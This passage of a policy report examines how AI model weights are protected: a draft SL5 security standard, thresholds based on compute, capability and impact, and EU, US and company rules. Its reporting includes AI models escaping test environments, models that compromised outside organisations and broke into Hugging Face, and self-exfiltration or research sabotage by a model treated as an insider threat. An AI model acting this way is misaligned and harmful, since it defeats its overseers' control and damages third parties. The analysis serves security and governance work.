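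In other respects the draft is broader than RAND's report, which covered only theft of weights. The draft also aims to prevent tampering and disruption, and to protect research, software, and the data going into and out of the models.

#### An addition to the NIST catalogue

The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies and many companies already use. Many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One calls for "a diverse set of information technologies" in components that the organisation chooses. The draft reprints this control, fills in the blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and adds that each connection needs at least two of them in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. A developer that already follows the NIST catalogue can therefore see what SL5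 would add.

The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Test a sample of AI chips before accepting them |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Agree security features with chip makers during the design phase |
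| System and information integrity | 5 | Use chips that run only cryptographically signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Install interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Personnel security | 3 | Vet staff more deeply the more they can reach |
| Configuration management | 1 | Ban interactive coding on machines with access to the weights |
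| Identification and authentication | 1 | Make chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Program management | 1 | Run an insider-threat programme |

Ten of the controls mainly refer developers to an existing NIST guide on supply chains, so less is new than the number of controls suggests. SL5 would also require more than these controls, because the full standard is meant to build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, a demanding set of cloud security rules. Only the parts that take years to prepare have been written so far.

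Work on SL5 has to start early because some of its protections take a long time to put in place. The draft requires an AI chip to keep its memory closed to the computer it is installed in, even if an attacker controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. Manufacturers have to include such features before they finalise a chip's design, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. Secure buildings and vetted staff also take a long time to arrange.

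#### How the design would limit a theft

The weights would be in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside the already isolated SL5 network. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. AI systems could still run research experiments elsewhere on the network, under looser rules.

Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave. The draft does not set a figure, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limit is 1 million bits per second, copying them out would take 16 million seconds, about six months. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text every second, plenty for many research tasks. According to the draft, the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs.

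Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites, because the sites would normally exchange huge amounts of data. The paper lists as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance connections well enough against a state.

The buildings would follow the US intelligence community's standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, with shielding against stray signals and a ban on wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. But a company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can. The draft uses a private version of the government's background questionnaire, but says that without government help this would probably not be enough against spies.

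#### Who chooses the models

SL5 protection applies to "covered models", which the draft defines as frontier models that pass capability thresholds each organisation sets for itself. The draft does not list the capabilities that should count, apart from describing automated AI research as a primary use case. Even a standard built around an attacker therefore needs a capability threshold to determine which models it covers.

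### What a known attacker makes possible

Once the attacker is defined, a designer can work backwards from the attacks it could carry out to the controls that would stop them. This shows which expensive measures are necessary. Shielding a building against stray signals, for example, makes little sense if the strongest expected attacker is a lone hacker, but is hard to avoid if the profile includes intelligence agencies. Working backwards also exposes gaps in protection. RAND points out that more spending on software security does not make up for weak protection against bribery, because an attacker can reach the weights by either route.

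A defined attacker also gives testers someone to imitate. RAND's security levels include outside security reviews from SL2 up. At SL3, an elite, well-funded external team receives the system's design and code and tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers must try to extract the weights, both manually and automatically, and need experience with intelligence agencies. Like the mock attacks at nuclear plants, these exercises can reveal weaknesses that would not show up in a document review.

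### How much do outsiders know about state attackers?

The profile for the most capable states is partly guesswork, since they hide their best methods. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An assessment based on publicly known attacks would underestimate such states, and a developer might build an expensive defence against the wrong methods.

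RAND responded by consulting people with government experience and assuming that capable attackers have methods unknown to outsiders, which is why it recommends many independent layers of defence. From SL4 upwards, RAND also included hardware limits on outgoing data. The SL5 draft relies on the same measure, which should slow a thief down even if the developer never detects the break-in. These limits are a good defence against the theft of very large files, but they do much less to protect an algorithmic insight that fits into a short message, or to stop a saboteur who only needs to get data in. The SL5 draft requires developers to screen incoming data for content designed to corrupt their models, but acknowledges that current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

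### Can anyone verify a level?

No test team can reproduce an OC5 operation. A nuclear plant's mock attackers can match the numbers and weapons in the NRC's profile, but no AI company can hire 1,000 experts with secret knowledge to work for several years. Even if a smaller test team fails to steal the weights, a state might still succeed.

Testers can make up part of the difference by starting with advantages a real attacker would have to work to get, such as the design documents, the source code or an employee's account. They can also test one layer at a time, assuming the others have failed. These methods make a test stricter and cheaper, though nobody can calculate how many ordinary testers with a head start would match an intelligence agency.

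Another approach is to inspect the controls. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 give an auditor a specific list to check, and the SL5 draft could eventually do the same for the highest level. However, passing such an audit would show that the developer had followed the experts' advice, not that the attacker would fail. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Inspection is more convincing for SL3 than for SL5, because the experts broadly agreed on SL3 and differed mainly over details.

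The inspector's independence matters too. The SL5 draft has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities, but asks whether this provides meaningful assurance. Outsiders currently have little evidence for judging a company's security. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times attributed the current ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report.

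### Dangers without an outside attacker

IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* lists as a drawback of organising security around threats that it focuses only on adversaries. Accidental leaks and failed backups involve no attacker, so a security plan based on an adversary profile can miss them. Many defences against attackers also help with accidents, but a developer that plans only for attackers may neglect ordinary reliability.

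An AI system that acts against its developer is a harder case, because the system being protected is also the threat. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such a model, which is plausible for the limit on outgoing data and the ban on unsigned code. But the attacker profile describes human teams with budgets and careers. Background checks do not work on a model, and the first version contains no measures specifically for this danger.

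### Choosing a weak opponent

A company that chooses which attacker it must withstand has a reason to choose one it can already stop, since it would have to pay for any stronger defence. The SL5 draft fixes the attacker but lets the company decide which models to cover, so the company could set its capability threshold just above its best model. The first grid standards similarly let American utilities decide which of their assets were critical, and most identified none.

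In fairness, these frameworks were never meant to settle the matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a developer would need if it wanted, or was expected, to stop a given attacker, and leave that decision to others. The SL5 draft is voluntary, and a company that adopts it but applies it to no systems gains little security. A public scale also makes a weak choice easier to notice, since a developer that announces SL2 for its most dangerous model publicly admits it is not prepared for organised crime. But this works only if the developer announces its choice and the claim is true. A law that required SL5 for "covered models" but let developers define the term would give them the same incentive that the utilities had, so the legislator would have to set the capability threshold as well as the attacker.

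## How can protected AI systems be picked by compute, capability or impact?

Legislators can decide which AI models need protection by looking at how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, or how much harm would follow if somebody compromised it. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but has to test a model to find out what it can do. Estimating the harm also requires a judgement about how an attacker would use the model.

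### Estimating training computation

The usual estimate for a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) for every piece of text, is:

**Training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate for these models counts only the parameters used.

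Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for the strictest tier sketched by Mitch and colleagues.

A regulator can check the reported total against the developer's hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and need about 69 days for this training run. If the developer used the same chips for six months and reported the same total, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation.

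*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but still recommends it as a first filter because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. Early forecasts are especially useful for security because protection has to be in place by the time there are weights to steal. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests a similar approach. A compute threshold would identify models for a closer look, and developers would then check whether each one was materially more capable than a reference model.

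A compute threshold has to specify which computation counts. Developers often continue training a model after the main run, and some use one model to generate training data for another. If the rule covers only the main run, a developer can move work out of that run to stay below the threshold.

### Defining and testing a dangerous ability

A capability threshold starts with a description of something a model should not be able to do without extra safeguards. For cyberattacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers describe one or both of two abilities: helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. Developers use several kinds of test to look for them:

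- In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to solve a set security task, such as breaking into an isolated computer. Success is easy to score, but the model may have seen published solutions during training.
- Cyber ranges simulate a whole network, so they test planning over many steps. They may have no defenders, which makes them easier than a real target.
- Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks. They make models easy to compare until the best ones get nearly everything right.
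- In red-team exercises, security experts probe the model for abilities that standard tests miss.
- Controlled trials compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

To turn test results into a capability level, *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI systems, proposes grouping the tests by difficulty, running each several times and finding the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a set figure, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds at 98%, 80%, 35%, 12% and 2% of attempts at difficulties 1 to 5. Its capability level is 4 with a 10% cut-off and 2 with a 50% cut-off. The lower cut-off makes more sense if failed attempts do an attacker little harm, because a tool that works one time in ten is still very useful to them.

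Testers can't tell whether a model is dangerous from its capability level alone. They also need a threat model, which describes how somebody could cause harm and which abilities they would need. The same harm can often be caused in several ways, and Irregular counts a model as posing the risk if it has every ability needed for at least one of them. For example, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant on its own to a fully autonomous attack on a large company's network, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has even basic knowledge of how to exploit flaws and move from one computer to another.

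Developers often run these tests before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The tests without safeguards matter most for deciding how well to guard the weights, since a thief can remove the safeguards. Testers should also give the model good hacking tools, as a capable thief would. There is no standard way to do this, so two developers can get different results for equally capable models.

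### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

Most capability thresholds start from an ability that seems alarming. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from the level of risk society will accept, as some other industries do. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of plant operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

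To apply this to AI, the regulator or developer would model the steps from a dangerous capability to the harm, then find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody steals a certain model and causes a catastrophe with it. The chance of theft is 5%, and the chance that the thief then attempts a catastrophic attack is 20%. The chance of both is 1%, so the risk stays within the limit if the attack has at most a 10% chance of success. If experts put that chance at 4% for a model at capability level 3 and 15% at level 4, the threshold should be level 4.

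The same calculation shows how much protection would be enough. At level 4 the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.0015, or 1.5 in 1,000. If better security reduced the chance of theft to 0.5%, the risk would fall to 0.15 in 1,000, well within the limit.

The chance of an attempt is again the weakest input. If it were 10% instead of 20%, a level 4 model would be within the limit even with the original security. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, and warn that fixed limits may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They advise using the estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

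### What the cyber thresholds lack

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI companies' published cyber thresholds and found them hard to apply. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Many also leave unclear what to compare the model with, or whether testers should assume its user is a novice or an expert. The Frontier Model Forum largely accepts the point about vague wording. It reports that developers still have to judge for themselves how much help is "significant", and that it remains unclear what combination of test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

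A few developers have used numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity. OpenAI later dropped its figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

They also criticise the emphasis on new kinds of attack, such as finding previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. Before AI can do this, it may do a lot of damage by making ordinary methods easier to use. In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to carry out data extortion against 17 organisations in a month. A threshold based on novel attacks could miss a model that enables hundreds of people to do the same.

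Their other main objection is that thresholds treat risk as yes-or-no. They propose Bayesian networks, which link factors such as a model's abilities and an attacker's skill through probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. This would make the assumptions easier to inspect, although many of the probabilities would still come from expert judgement. But a security law eventually needs a yes-or-no answer, because a developer must know whether the law applies. The objection is therefore stronger against how companies weigh evidence than against having a threshold at all.

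The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers mostly consider how a model would help unskilled attackers, and generally do not discuss what well-resourced experts could do with it. This is a gap for a rule about theft, because anyone who can steal weights from a guarded company is likely to be skilled or to work for a state. A state intelligence service may gain little from a tool that turns novices into competent hackers, but a lot from one that speeds up its best hackers. Tests with novices are still relevant if the thief might sell or publish the weights, but a security rule needs tests with experts too.

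### Weights can be stolen before the tests are finished

Capability thresholds were developed largely to decide when a model is safe to release. Testing a finished model works reasonably well for that purpose, because the developer can delay the release until testing is done. But a thief can steal the weights before then. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and a copy from near the end may be almost as capable as the final model. If stronger security begins only when testers confirm a dangerous ability, the model is under-protected throughout training and testing.

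Stronger security also takes months or years to build, so a developer that learns in the last week of testing that its model needs SL3 cannot provide it within days.

Testing can create risks. In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A misunderstanding with the company running the tests caused the incident. Nobody stole any weights, but the incident suggests that the isolation around a test can fail, so isolation should not be the only protection for a model whose abilities are still unknown.

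One solution is to use the compute estimate as a provisional trigger for protection. A developer planning a run above the compute threshold would have the stronger defences ready before training, test the model at intervals, and relax the defences if the results showed it was harmless. The developer would sometimes pay for protection it did not need, but that mistake is easier to correct than leaving a dangerous model underprotected, because nobody can recall stolen weights. For a model below the compute threshold, the developer would still need to test partly trained versions and set the capability threshold low enough to leave time to act.

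### Sorting AI systems by use and consequence

Impact categories would let a regulator classify an AI system by the damage a breach could do, without first choosing a list of dangerous abilities. NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI by writing "overlays", which adjust a standard set of controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists five kinds: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and systems run by AI developers.

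In a draft outline for the predictive AI overlay, NIST (2026) assumes that the system has a moderate impact under FIPS 199 and that its owner already applies the standard controls for that level. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it. The outline was still the project's latest draft in October 2026. That month, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* to follow an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

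A moderate impact rating seems reasonable for the two uses in the outline, predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. An intruder could cause a breakdown, expose applicants' CVs or influence who gets an interview. The harm could be serious, but it depends mostly on what the organisation uses the system for.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them for purposes other than the owner's. Suppose a company screens applicants with a powerful general-purpose model on its own servers. The system is moderate impact when judged by that use. But if the model is also good at finding flaws in software, a thief can use the weights to attack hospitals or banks. To rate the harm of disclosure correctly, the company would have to know what the model can do, which requires the same tests as a capability threshold. An impact category therefore cannot replace capability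 testing when the risk is stolen weights.

FIPS 199 does leave room for a higher rating. It defines impact as harm to an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals, and the high level includes loss of life. An assessor could reasonably give that rating to the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon. But officials who rate an information system usually think about their agency's own work and the people whose records it holds, so they can easily overlook attacks on other people with a copied model.

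High is also the top of the scale, so a model whose theft could contribute to thousands of deaths would be in the same category, with the same standard controls, as an ordinary high-impact database. A regulator could deal with this by rating the weights separately from the service that uses them and adding a category above high.

These problems are much smaller for an organisation that uses a model through another company's service. It never holds the weights, so its main concerns are its own data, the accuracy of the outputs and what happens if the service stops. Impact categories suit these concerns fairly well. NIST lists model weights among the components its overlays will cover, so the planned volume for developers could eventually address weight theft more directly.

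### Where each criterion goes wrong

Any of the three criteria can include a system that needs little protection or miss one that needs a lot.

| Criterion | Might include needlessly | Might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A very large model that only forecasts the weather | A small model trained on the outputs of a large one |
| Capability | A model that memorised the solutions to published tests | A model whose testers used weaker tools than an attacker would |
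| Impact | A hospital's bed-planning model, if an outage would endanger patients but the weights are useless to a thief | A dangerous general-purpose model that a company uses for routine office work |

The hospital mainly needs a reliable backup, but FIPS 200 applies the highest rating to the whole system, so the hospital would also have to use strict controls against disclosure.

**Distilled models.** Suppose a developer uses the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example to train a smaller one with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 250 times less. It will be weaker overall, but may keep much of the larger model's skill in a narrow field. A rule could add the larger model's compute to the total. This would work when one company trained both models, but a company that distilled a rival's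 model through its public service would not know how much compute the rival had used. A capability test avoids this problem by measuring the smaller model directly, but if the rule uses compute to decide which models to test, it would not require anyone to test this one.

**Models used in combination.** According to Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a combination of its models had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A tester who examines each model alone may not find what several can do together. An attacker could also combine stolen models, using one to find flaws and another to exploit them. A threshold for individual systems does not measure these combined capabilities, just as a threshold for individual power plants does not measure the combined effect of the grid's smaller plants.

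Small increases in risk can also add up over time. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". It can happen when developers measure how much a new model adds to the risk from existing tools. Suppose a rule covers any model that raises the chance of a successful attack by more than 5% compared with earlier tools. If ten models in turn each raise it by 4%, none is covered, but the chance ends up 48% higher, because 1.04¹⁰ is about 1.48. Measuring from a fixed date avoids this. However, a developer might then have to keep restrictions that no longer make much difference because its competitors have released similar models without them.

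**Models no more dangerous than public ones.** Choosing a baseline is easier for theft than for release. If anybody can download an equally capable model, stealing one gives the thief little, and expensive protection against theft is mostly wasted. A compute threshold will still include such models, since training an unremarkable model can take a lot of compute. Exempting them would make sense, but only where the comparable model's weights are public. A rival model available only through a monitored service is a poor comparison, because its owner can refuse requests and block users. The exemption should not cover protection against sabotage, because a hospital that runs a freely available model still needs to prevent others from tampering with its copy.

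Jackson and colleagues warn that if developers compare new models with older AI systems, they may gradually come to accept dangerous abilities, because each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do without any AI would make that drift easier to see.

### The dispute over "precursor" traits

A legislator can try to avoid missing anything by defining the covered systems very broadly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows the difficulty of this approach. The bill proposes a ban rather than a security rule, but it selects systems by capability. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of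 tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach human level.

The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said current models can already do both. If so, the bill would outlaw models that the leading developers already have.

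Covering today's strongest models seems to be partly what the bill's sponsors want, so it is not necessarily a drafting mistake. In the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar promised that the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Whether covering these models is desirable is a political question. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

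The objection is stronger for less advanced systems. An ordinary coding assistant speeds up AI research, and its developer cannot tell from the word "greatly" how much speedup is too much. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. With up to 20 years in prison at stake, a cautious developer might abandon a harmless product.

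*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence, argues that such laws need precise thresholds for specific precursors. It cites nuclear treaties, which succeeded by banning concrete steps towards a weapon. According to Mondaq, a British private member's bill introduced the same month as the American one would have "precursors" monitored and restricted. The bill uses the word to mean something easier to count, the resources and inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence.

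A security law could borrow from both bills with less risk, because a developer included by mistake would have to pay for better defences but could keep its model. The law would still need a test that developers can apply in advance. "Could accelerate AI research" is too vague for that, so a workable version would name the research tasks, the success rate that counts and the tools that testers must give the model.

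## How do current AI rules and company policies combine the two?

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly use training compute to select the models they cover, then let each developer decide which attackers to defend against. The leading companies' policies start with a model's capabilities. Some describe attackers in more detail than the laws do, but a company can rewrite its policy at any time. RAND has sketched a law under which the government would decide both which models are covered and which attackers developers must defend against.

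### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Compute is therefore a first filter, followed by a judgement about capability. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for models in this class. The term leaves open how much protection is required, as does "adequate protection" in American nuclear law.

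The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, fills in some of the detail. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

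Signatories sort each systemic risk into tiers, which must be measurable and defined by capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached, which gives the developer some warning of what to prepare for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the measure that sets these requirements in its comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

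Under the Code's Security Goal, signatories must specify which threat actors their defences are meant to stop, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The Code sets no minimum for these attackers' skill or resources, so a developer could cover non-state outsiders by planning for either a lone hacker or a criminal syndicate with a million dollars. It has to include foreign intelligence services only if it says it expects attacks from them.

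The Code also lists security controls for unreleased models. These limit the harm that could result from a weak Security Goal. Developers must keep a register of every device and location that holds model parameters, prevent copying to devices they do not manage, restrict access to the buildings, and inspect them. They may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

The third draft, from March 2025, required security of at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and higher levels where the developer's own framework called for them. The final text of July 2025 dropped the fixed level. No company met SL3 that month, so the draft might have put every signatory in breach from the start, and a standard tied to one research report could have quickly become outdated. But without the fixed level, two signatories can comply with very different defences, and the regulator has to argue with each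 about whether it has planned for a strong enough attacker.

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. However, the exemption covers the whole commitment, so the Code also does not require controls that would hinder an intruder who wants to tamper with the exempt model's weights. A separate exception, for "similarly safe or safer" models, concerns the publication of summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

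Signatories send their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased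 weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

That phrase covers every possible attacker, from a student to a foreign army, so it doesn't set a level of protection. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it. This gives developers a reason to be vague about attackers, because one that promises to stop foreign spies and fails takes a legal risk it could have avoided by promising less.

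New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have required protection that reduces the risk from "sophisticated actors", and it covered some models distilled from larger ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul brought the law close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

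In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Companies have kept complying. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework for the California law and the EU Code.

The federal government can also set security rules more narrowly, through its own purchases. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, including their model weights, and to apply it through contracts. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. Congress told the department to give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest attackers most, so the expected attacker helps determine which systems are protected. This is less of a problem than it would be in a general law, because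 the department has the intelligence needed to judge which attackers want which systems. But the framework covers only contractors, and Congress left the department to decide how strong an attacker it must defend against.

An earlier federal rule would have reached further. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to most of the world. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless their weights were already public. The rule identified adversaries mainly by location, since the department would decide on licences largely by destination. It regulated transfers by the owner and would not have prevented theft. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

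Later federal bills have had other aims. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would outlaw certain systems instead of securing them. By contrast, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they control, a far wider group than any of the compute thresholds would cover.

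### RAND's SAFE-AI proposal

SAFE-AI, a mandatory regime proposed by Mitch and colleagues, comes closest to a full combined rule for AI. Congress would turn an office in the Department of Commerce into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would set compute thresholds. The report gives illustrative thresholds.

| Tier | Training compute | Security duty | Main check |
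|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Baseline controls, plus outcomes that stop nation-states | Regular audits and government penetration tests |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | A security plan that meets the baseline controls | Yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Below 10²³ FLOP | Registration and the baseline controls | Self-certification |

The baseline would consist of fixed controls. For tier 1, the regulator would define outcomes and let each developer choose how to achieve them. One such outcome is to keep sophisticated nation-state actors from stealing or tampering with the weights. According to the proposal's notes, the baseline could generally align with RAND's security level 3 (SL3), and the outcomes would aim for security consistent with SL3 and SL4.

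The second note does not fit the goal. SL3 is not meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups, so a developer with SL3 security would not achieve the outcome. SL4 fits better, but it is not meant to stop the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which might well include an attempt to steal the world's best AI model. RAND's levels also cover only theft, whereas the outcome includes tampering.

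A drafter could fix the mismatch between the stated goal and SL3 by requiring SL4 and adding separate duties against sabotage, or by weakening the goal to match SL3. The vagueness may have been deliberate, since the notes use words such as "generally" and a regulator in 2025 could hardly have demanded SL4 immediately from companies that had not reached SL3.

The lower tiers have the opposite problem. Read literally, Mitch and colleagues' proposal would require the developer of a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, such as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, to meet baseline controls near SL3 and then certify its own compliance. They presumably did not intend this, because they say that duties should be proportionate to risk and to a developer's means. A lighter baseline for tier 3 would fit that principle better.

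Tier 2 is also very broad. It includes models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and SAFE-AI would not require their developers to prepare for attacks by states.

The proposed checks are much stronger than those in existing AI law. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a risk report every quarter. Government experts, such as those from the National Security Agency, could test higher-tier developers' security by attacking their systems. A developer that failed an audit would first get a plan with deadlines, such as 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one.

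If the company still did not comply, fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each further day. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with revenue of $500 million would reach that cap with the initial fine, so the daily fines would add nothing. For a young company with a powerful model and few sales, the regulator's power to suspend training or deployment would matter more than fines.

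### Anthropic's changing attacker

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. METR found that 11 of them promised to protect model weights and nine defined capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about attackers and has changed the most.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from May 2025, required a package of defences called the ASL-3 Security Standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons. It also applied to a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The standard came with an adversary profile:

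- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

The company added most of that last exclusion in version 2.2, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3 because SL3 covers such insiders.

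Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for this in its changelog. The first is that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The second is that few employees could steal the weights. The first reason is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy private. But a single employee could also publish the weights, which would give everyone a model without safeguards at once, and the company could not patch that the way it can patch a trick. Having few employees who could steal the weights makes this less likely, but it does not reduce the harm if it happens.

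Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy reserved defence against states for a higher standard, ASL-4. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required at least ASL-4. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
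|---|---|---|
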